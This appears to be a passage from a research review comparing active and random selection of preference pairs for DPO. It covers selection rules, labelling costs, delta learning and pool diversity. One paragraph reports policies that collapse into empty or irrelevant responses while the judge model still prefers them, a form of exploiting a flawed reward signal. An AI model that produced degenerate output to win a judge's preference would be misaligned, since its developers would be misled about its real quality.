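| Task | Policy and judge | Win rate, random / active | Benchmark change, random | Benchmark change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B, Beaver | 54.9 / 75.9 | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | −11.54 ± 16.03 | −0.88 ± 0.95 |
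| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B, DeBERTa | 78.9 / 97.4 | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa | 80.7 / 43.9 | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |
| Instructions | Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 45.9 / 53.4 | −10.44 ± 17.88 | −0.68 ± 0.72 |
| Instructions | Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork | 42.6 / 61.5 | −9.44 ± 15.78 | −9.50 ± 14.57 |
| Instructions | Gemma-2B, Skywork | 53.0 / 56.0 | −9.63 ± 17.11 | −9.40 ± 16.83 |

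Three runs would give a mean of −9.55 with a standard deviation of 15.90 if two stayed almost unchanged and one lost about 28 points. So these averages probably reflect occasional large losses rather than a general decline.

Oh and colleagues report examples of such failures. In a run with Gemma-2B as the policy and Beaver as the judge, the average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 steps, and after 500 steps every sampled response was empty. Even then, Beaver preferred the policy to its starting model more than 70% of the time. In another example, with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about naphthalene with a remark about a rigged election.

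In the abstract, Oh and colleagues write that active selection does not reduce this collapse, or the variation between runs, significantly better than random selection does. The harmlessness results fit poorly with this claim. Three settings show signs of collapse under random selection but none under the active rule, whose win rate in those settings was also 18 to 23 points higher. In the main text, they acknowledge that the rule seems to prevent collapse in fragile settings, but say this never leads to meaningful gains in win rate, which is hard to reconcile with the results in these three settings.

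The abstract's claim looks better across all the tasks than on general instructions alone, where the active rule shows signs of collapse in three settings, including one where random selection was stable. If each large standard deviation comes from one bad run, random selection collapsed in 6 of 81 runs and the active rule in 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three seeds per setting are too few to measure how often such a rare collapse happens.

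With DeBERTa, the active policies reached win rates of about 97% without collapsing, so they must have moved more than a little. Smaller updates therefore don't seem to explain the protection on harmlessness, although a large-margin rule might train the policy more slowly because confident pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have little weight.

### Is a rich pool the reason?

Oh and colleagues' explanation is that, because strong pretraining leaves mostly style to adjust, the policy's own responses form a rich pool, and random pairs from such a pool are good enough.

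The experiments don't vary the first step. All four policies are fairly recent models, and none of the runs uses an older model like those Muldrew and colleagues used. Comparing the two studies can't make up for this, because the training also differed. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original model after each batch of labels and trained for 50 or 70 passes, while Oh and colleagues updated one policy continuously, with four updates per batch.

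No evidence supports the second step, because Oh and colleagues did not measure how rich their pools were. They also never state how many responses per prompt, $M$, the policy generated, though their description of the margin step mentions two. If $M$ was 2, each prompt offered only one pair, so the rule could choose between prompts but not between responses, and the richness of an individual pool could not have mattered.

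The third step fits the results poorly. If most pairs were informative, almost any rule should roughly match random selection. But the active rule did clearly worse than random selection with every GPT-5 judge, and on general instructions it lost the entire benefit of training. The choice of pairs must therefore have made a considerable difference, and the size of the loss suggests that something was wrong with the pairs the rule selected.

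#### A poor rule

The most likely cause is the selection rule itself. Yang and colleagues had already found that choosing pairs with large margins worked worse than random selection on Llama-3-8B, and Lin and colleagues had found the same on Llama-2-7B. Oh and colleagues tested only this kind of active selection, which they list as a limitation. They did not try small margins or ActiveDPO.

The rule also ignores how similar the selected pairs are to each other. Each pair could be informative alone, but fifty pairs that teach the same thing are much less useful than fifty that teach different things. Random selection spreads labels over all kinds of prompts, while an entropy ranking may keep selecting the same kind. This is close to what Oh and colleagues call "cheap diversity", but here the diversity comes from how random selection uses the pool, so it would also help if the pool were only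 moderately rich. Optimal design accounts for similarity directly, since a second pair like the first adds little to $H$.

#### Noisy judges

Wrong labels have more influence on training when the margin is large. If the policy ranks a pair correctly with a margin of 3, a correct label has a weight of 0.047 and a wrong one 0.953. If the judge gives the wrong label 10% of the time, wrong labels contribute about 69% of the total weight on average, compared with 10% for a pair with no margin. A weak judge such as DeBERTa could therefore harm the active rule more than it harms random selection.

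Yet the active rule did not do consistently worse with weaker judges. On harmlessness, it often did well with DeBERTa, and its clearest losses came with GPT-5-mini. Judge noise may contribute, but it could explain the whole result only if GPT-5 were a surprisingly noisy judge. A different evaluator could also change the results, because most of the win rates come from the same judge that labelled the training pairs.

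#### Too many labels or too small a model

Selection may matter most when labels are scarce. Muldrew and colleagues used at most 768 labels, and Lin and colleagues labelled 50 pairs per round. Oh and colleagues trained for 625 steps of 64 pairs, with four updates per batch. That suggests about 10,000 labelled pairs, enough for random selection to cover most kinds of prompt. But Yang and colleagues still found an advantage for small margins with 5,000 to 20,000 pairs.

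Small model size is a weak explanation for a lack of gains from selection rules, because Muldrew and colleagues found gains on models with under a billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues expect differences between rules to shrink as models grow. However, Oh and colleagues leave open what happens at 70 billion parameters or more.

A direct test would keep Oh and colleagues' setup and vary the rule, the number of responses per prompt, or the variety of the pool, one at a time. Measuring the share of informative pairs would require labelling a random sample and checking how much each label changes the policy. Without such measurements, the study provides good evidence against one large-margin rule in online DPO, but little evidence on whether rich pools make selection unnecessary.

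### When selection repays its cost

Oh and colleagues report that one cycle of generating responses, selecting pairs and updating the policy took 180.93 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 8.95 seconds it took with random selection.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long labelling takes and how many random pairs are informative. As an illustration, suppose a fraction $p$ of random pairs and a fraction $q$ of selected pairs are informative, and labelling takes $L$ seconds per cycle with either method. The time per informative pair is then proportional to $(8.95 + L)/p$ for random selection and $(180.93 + L)/q$ for the rule. If $q$ is larger than $p$, the rule saves time when

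$$L > \frac{180.93\,p - 8.95\,q}{q - p}$$

| Informative random pairs ($p$) | Labelling time needed, perfect rule ($q = 1$) | Labelling time needed, good rule ($q = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 10% | 10 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 50% | 163 seconds | 206 seconds |
| 80% | 679 seconds | 1,367 seconds |

If 80% of random pairs are informative, a perfect selection rule saves time only when labelling takes more than about 680 seconds per cycle. If 10% are informative, the threshold is about 10 seconds. A small error rate doubles the threshold in the 80% case but hardly changes it in the 10% case.

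These thresholds are low when spread over a batch. If a cycle labels 64 pairs, the batch size in the experiments, 680 seconds is less than 11 seconds per pair. People often need longer than that to read two long responses, so with human labels a perfect selection rule could save time overall, even in a pool where informative pairs are common. A reward model can score pairs much faster, so random selection is hard to beat with reward-model labels unless informative pairs are rare.

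The calculation weights a second of the judge's time and a second of computing time equally. If the judge's time is given more weight, selection becomes worthwhile sooner. The calculation also assumes that every informative pair is equally useful and that both methods label the same number of pairs per cycle. The 20-fold difference comes from one implementation on one type of processor, and a rule that reuses log-probabilities from generation could be much faster.

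If a rule selects worse pairs than random selection does ($q < p$), it loses to random selection no matter how much labels cost. The results with GPT-5 judges suggest that this was true of the rule Oh and colleagues tested.

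## Selection rules tested on pools from many models

A developer can fill a candidate pool with responses from many language models instead of sampling every response from the policy. Quality then usually varies widely, because weak and strong models answer the same prompts, but the responses match the policy less closely. On such pools, some selection rules have clearly beaten random selection and others have done much worse.

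### Building the pool

*UltraFeedback* (2023), the dataset behind several of the experiments described above, set the pattern that later datasets followed. A judge scores four responses to each prompt, written by models from a larger collection, and the training pair consists of the best response and a random one of the other three. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a measure of pair quality, describes a method that saves the work of judging by assuming that the response from the stronger model is better.

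Using many models adds variety that is hard to get from a single model. *SIMPLEMIX* notes that responses from one policy often open with the same words.

DPO can perform worse when the training responses match the policy less closely. In *3D-Properties* (2024), an off-policy dataset for maths combined textbook-style solutions with wrong answers from an older model, Qwen1.5-7B. DPO did worse with this data than with pairs built from eight of the policy's own attempts per problem.

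### The ActiveUltraFeedback loop

The most thorough test of selection rules on such a pool comes from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their pool contains responses from 30 open models in 12 families, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters. They process the prompts in batches of 64:

1. All 30 models respond to each prompt.
2. A reward model predicts the quality of every response and how uncertain each prediction is.
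3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. The judge labels the pair.
5. The reward model trains on the pairs labelled so far.

This is offline DPO, because training starts only after the loop has covered all the prompts. Every pair is also off-policy, because the policy, Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning, is not one of the 30 models.

To estimate uncertainty, a frozen language model converts each response into a list of numbers, and 20 small networks each predict a reward from that list. Their average is the predicted reward $r$, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty $u$. The networks start from different random parameters, and a penalty holds each one near its own starting point, so they agree only where the labels have taught them to. The range for a response runs from $\underline r = r - cu$ to $\bar r = r + cu$, with $c$ set to 1 or 2. Under the Bradley-Terry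 model, the highest and lowest plausible probabilities that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

$$\bar p(i \succ j) = \sigma(\bar r_i - \underline r_j), \qquad \underline p(i \succ j) = \sigma(\underline r_i - \bar r_j)$$

The frozen model was already a strong reward model (Skywork Reward V2), so the rules benefited from the preference data used to train it as well as from the labels counted in the experiment.

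The judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Instead of taking its most likely answer, Melikidze and colleagues averaged the five possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. A response with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 therefore scores 4.4. This removed ties, which had affected 14.7% of pairs. Letting the judge reason before scoring made it less accurate, because it then put almost all the probability on one digit.

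### Nine ways to pick a pair

| Rule | Selected pair | Formula | Responses to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two | Uniform | 2 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses and one of the rest | Highest score of four | 4 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst according to the judge | Highest and lowest score | 30 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3-32B's response over Qwen3-0.6B's | Fixed | 0 |
| InfoMax | The pair with the least certain outcome | $\max_{i,j}\, \bar p(i \succ j) - \underline p(i \succ j)$ | 2 |
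| DTS | Two responses that may be the best | Highest value in each of two random draws | 2 |
| MaxMinLCB | The safest candidate for best, and its closest rival | $i$: $\max_i \min_j \underline p(i \succ j)$; then $j$: $\min_j \underline p(i \succ j)$ | 2 |
| DRTS | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | Highest value in one draw, lowest in another | 2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that the ranges allow | $\max_{i,j}\, \bar p(i \succ j)$ | 2 |

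DTS stands for double Thompson sampling. Each draw gives every response a random value from within its range, so an uncertain response sometimes gets the highest value. Melikidze and colleagues proposed DeltaUCB and DRTS, the reversed version of DTS.

For example, take a pool of four responses with these predictions:

| Response | Predicted reward | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
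| C | 0.0 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −2.0 | −2.3 to −1.7 |

DTS and MaxMinLCB pick A and B, the two strongest. InfoMax picks B and C, because B's chance of beating C could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. DeltaUCB picks A and D. DRTS picks A and D seven times out of eight, and B and D otherwise.

### Results after DPO

Melikidze and colleagues applied every rule to the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback and trained the same policy on each resulting dataset. They then averaged the improvement on four benchmarks: GSM8K, IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. A gain of 0.01 is one percentage point. The gap and the last column are calculated from their figures:

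| Rule | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gap | Mean gain | Gain without AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.036 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.025 |
| MaxMin | 4.93 | 1.61 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.052 |
| DeltaQwen | 4.55 | 2.92 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.077 |
| InfoMax | 3.67 | 3.16 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| DTS | 4.86 | 4.58 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.019 |
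| MaxMinLCB | 4.86 | 4.68 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.013 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.083 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.067 |

Every rule with an average gap below 1 gained at most 0.046, and those with a gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.111. A wider gap did not help beyond 1.6. MaxMin had the widest gap but gained less than DRTS, DeltaUCB or DeltaQwen.

The comparison between UltraFeedback's rule and DRTS is close to a controlled one, because their chosen responses had the same average score, 4.75. The rejected responses averaged 3.81 under UltraFeedback's rule and 1.97 under DRTS, and DRTS gained 9 points more. The benefit of DRTS over random selection also came mostly from the rejected responses, whose average score fell by 1.6, while that of the chosen responses rose by only 0.23. Most of the 30 models write good responses to these prompts, so changing the selection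 rule can improve the chosen response only slightly but can make the rejected one much worse.

The random baseline had as many labelled pairs as the active rules but no settings to tune. Melikidze and colleagues tried up to 12 settings for each rule that used the reward model and kept the one that performed best after training, which probably inflates the headline figures a little. DRTS and DeltaUCB were still far ahead of random selection over five seeds, averaging +0.114 and +0.101, with standard deviations of 0.006. AlpacaEval accounts for much of the lead, but DRTS remains 4.7 points ahead without it.

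DRTS also gained more than random selection on three other prompt collections, by 0.088 to 0.107 compared with 0.033 to 0.052. MaxMin and DeltaQwen beat DRTS on all three, so DRTS is not the best rule in general.

#### Why the search for the best response failed

InfoMax, DTS and MaxMinLCB come from research on *dueling bandits*, in which a system repeatedly compares two options to find the best one. DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to keep *regret* low, which means comparing good options. This suits a search engine that tests two rankings on real users, since a bad ranking would give those users worse results. In DPO, it produces pairs of excellent responses that barely differ. The judge's label is then nearly random, and even a correct label teaches the policy to avoid a response that may be better than anything the policy writes.

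InfoMax failed for another reason. The reward model's uncertainty was low for large recent models, which nearly always score well, and high for small older ones, which sometimes write a good response but often fail. InfoMax therefore repeatedly paired weak responses with each other. Its chosen responses, which DPO moves the policy towards, averaged only 3.67, almost a point below those of random selection.

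#### Labels saved and computation spent

The policy did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by DRTS or DeltaUCB than on 60,000 random pairs. This saves a lot of labeling work if people supply the labels.

DRTS saves less if a language model does the labelling. Generating all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, judging them all took another 600, and the selection loop took 32. Random selection can choose two of the 30 models before generating any responses, so 60,000 random pairs would need only about 40 hours of generation and 40 of judging. Ten thousand DRTS pairs would need about 100 hours of generation, 7 of judging and 5 for the loop. On this rough estimate, DRTS uses more computation than random selection even though it needs only a sixth as many labels.

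### Other losses and reward models

Melikidze and colleagues also trained policies with IPO and SimPO, and used the same pairs to train a reward model, which they tested on a benchmark called RewardBench 2. The table gives the gain in each case:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.036 | +0.135 | +0.181 | +0.287 |
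| MaxMin | +0.111 | +0.151 | +0.148 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 | +0.297 |
| DTS | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.007 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 | +0.339 |

DRTS beats random selection by 8.1 points with DPO, 3.5 with IPO and 1.5 with SimPO. In a separate test of SimPO, the standard deviation between seeds was 1.5 points, so the SimPO lead may be noise. Random pairs with SimPO (+0.166) beat the best rule with DPO (+0.137). Changing the loss therefore helped more than changing the rule, although random selection needed a large dataset to do this well with IPO and SimPO.

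For training reward models, random selection was far better than DeltaQwen and somewhat better than DTS and MaxMinLCB. InfoMax, which was nearly useless for DPO, slightly outperformed random selection. A reward model has to score many kinds of responses, so it benefits from varied comparisons. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from the same two models, and Melikidze and colleagues attribute its poor results outside DPO to this lack of diversity.

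### Changing the pool but not the rule

One of their experiments kept the policy and the rule fixed and changed only the pool. They ran DRTS on four sets of models:

| Models in the pool | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.060 | +0.019 | +0.129 | +0.240 | +0.112 |
| 15 largest | +0.011 | −0.001 | −0.003 | +0.059 | +0.017 |
| 15 smallest | +0.050 | +0.036 | +0.100 | +0.105 | +0.073 |
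| 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.070 | +0.025 | +0.114 | +0.152 | +0.090 |

(The gain for all 30 models is lower than the +0.127 in the main comparison but close to the average over five seeds.)

The 15 largest models, all with at least 27 billion parameters, made by far the worst pool. With it, DRTS did no better than the dueling-bandit rules did with all 30 models. The 15 smallest models gave more than four times the gain of the 15 largest. Ten models from the two extremes of size did better still, and when AlpacaEval is excluded, their average gain equals that of the full pool, about 0.07.

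Melikidze and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than the number of models. This diversity is mainly a spread in quality, since they did not count the different ideas in each pool. They also did not run random selection on the three smaller pools, so the experiment does not show how much DRTS gained over it there. Random pairs from the 15 largest models might have done just as badly as the DRTS pairs.

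### The delta learning hypothesis

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. DRTS, DeltaUCB and DeltaQwen all build on this idea.

In one experiment, DPO moved the policy in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past either one. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially averaged 5.9 bold section headings per response. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1, and when both responses had three headings, it hardly changed.

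To see whether this works for general quality, Geng and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model that Melikidze and colleagues later used. They paired responses from two small models of the same family and always labelled the larger model's response as better, without a judge:

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Policy's average score |
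|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Various, mostly larger models | 63.0 |

The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks. Training on pairs from two small Qwen models matched the score from training on the original dataset, which was built with much stronger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgments. The labels on the Qwen pairs agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and replacing them with GPT-4o's labels did not improve the average score.

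Geng and colleagues also explain why this can work, using a linear classifier as the student and two others as teachers. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosine similarities between the correct parameters and those of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it along the difference between the two teachers' parameters. It improves, at least at first, if

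$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far this movement reinforces the errors that the student already makes. Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. The similarities are then about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is 0.096. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular, so $N$ is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student. Language models learn from much of the same text, however, so their errors may be less independent than the proof assumes.

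#### Limits of the gap

Geng and colleagues then trained on all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen2.5 models. Performance rose with the average quality gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. (This threshold does not carry over to the gaps in the ActiveUltraFeedback results, which come from a different judge and mostly from pairs that the judge had put in order.)

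The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, up to a point. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than the policy, gave a smaller improvement than their gap predicted. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the policy's own, better ones added little.

Two of the 21 pairs made the policy worse. In both, the chosen responses came from the 72B model, and the rejected ones came from either the 32B or the 14B model. The chosen and rejected responses both became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid rejected responses that were better than its own. This could also explain the poor result with the 15 largest models in ActiveUltraFeedback.

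#### Use in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, describes applying the idea to reasoning. Further supervised fine-tuning on the available reasoning examples had stopped helping, so the developers paired them with much worse ones. The preferred responses came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing these pairs to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its sub-networks. At first, DPO made the model less accurate, though the same recipe did not harm a conventional model. The developers solved the problem by switching off the mechanisms that balance the load between sub-networks.

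### The weakness of a single pair of models

If the same model always writes the chosen response, the policy can learn to imitate that model's habits instead of what makes its responses better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how strong this false clue is. Suppose a harmless habit, such as using bullet points, appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's. Someone who looks only at the habit, and guesses when it does not separate the two responses, identifies the chosen one with probability

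$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose one model writes every chosen response and uses bullet points 80% of the time, while another writes every rejected response and uses them 30% of the time. Picking the response with bullet points, and guessing at random when both or neither have them, then identifies the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not make this clue less reliable. A mixed pool does, because the model that uses bullet points more often sometimes writes the rejected response.

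In real pairs, length and formatting can be strong clues to which response was chosen. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas in a dataset built from many models, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that used only formatting perfectly separated chosen from rejected maths solutions.

Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B on that multi-model dataset and on versions of it rewritten by single pairs of models. The original improved the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the single pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average. The original also used a language-model judge, so the number of models was not the only difference. To remove the judge, they built a dataset from nine models and ordered the responses by the models' benchmark scores. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain for three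 of the four policies, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B. But the single pairs had been ordered by model size, so the ordering method differed too. The largest gains came on IFEval, one of the benchmarks used to order the responses.

These results are hard to reconcile with DeltaQwen's success in ActiveUltraFeedback, where using a single pair of models gave the largest gain with DPO. However, DeltaQwen's poor reward model and its weaker results with IPO and SimPO fit Curci and colleagues' explanation. Most of the policies they trained were finished chat models, which may have had less to gain from a crude training signal than a model that had only been through supervised fine-tuning.

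### Chosen quality or the gap?

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses mattered most and the gap very little. This seems to contradict delta learning, but the experiments varied different things. In ActiveUltraFeedback, the chosen responses averaged between 4.5 and 4.9 under every rule except InfoMax, while the gap ranged from 0.2 to 3.3, so the gap could affect the results much more than chosen quality could. Pan and colleagues compared chosen responses of very different quality, and even their narrowest average gap was more than one unit of reward, which may already have been wide enough that widening it further made little difference.

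Most of these results fit a simple rule. The gap between the two responses matters until they are clearly different, and the quality of the chosen response matters until it reaches about the policy's own level. Geng and colleagues saw both effects level off in the same set of experiments. This reading is tentative because Pan and colleagues used a different reward scale and did not report how the policy's own responses scored on it.

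### Comparing the two kinds of pool

Active selection gained 8 points over random selection in ActiveUltraFeedback, whereas Oh and colleagues found no reliable gain on the policy's own responses. It would be tempting to credit the pool, but almost everything else differed as well:

| | Oh and colleagues | Melikidze and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | From the current policy | From 30 other models |
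| Basis of the rule | The policy's own probabilities | A separate reward model |
| Judge | Several reward models and GPT-5 models | Qwen3-235B |
| Training | Online | Offline |
| Measure of success | Win rate against the starting model | Four benchmarks |

The reward each rule uses could alone explain the difference. A policy's implicit reward is a poor guide to the quality of its own responses, while Melikidze and colleagues started from a strong reward model. The pools may also matter, since it is easier to tell a 671-billion-parameter model's response from a 0.5-billion-parameter model's than to rank two samples from one policy. Neither team tested its rule on the other kind of pool. Running DRTS and random selection on both kinds, with the same policy, judge and loss, would separate the effect of the pool from that of the rule.

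*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, separates the source of the responses from the gap between them. It used the same Tülu policy, with four of the policy's own responses and four from other models for each prompt, and gave every dataset the same distribution of gaps. Pairing one of the policy's responses with one from another model worked best, beating pairs from other models alone by 1.4 points and pairs from the policy alone by 2.6. Pairs from other models alone therefore beat pairs from the policy alone by about a point, even with equal gaps. However, the policy's responses were generated before training, so the experiment didn't test fresh ones, and the chosen responses from other models may simply have been better.
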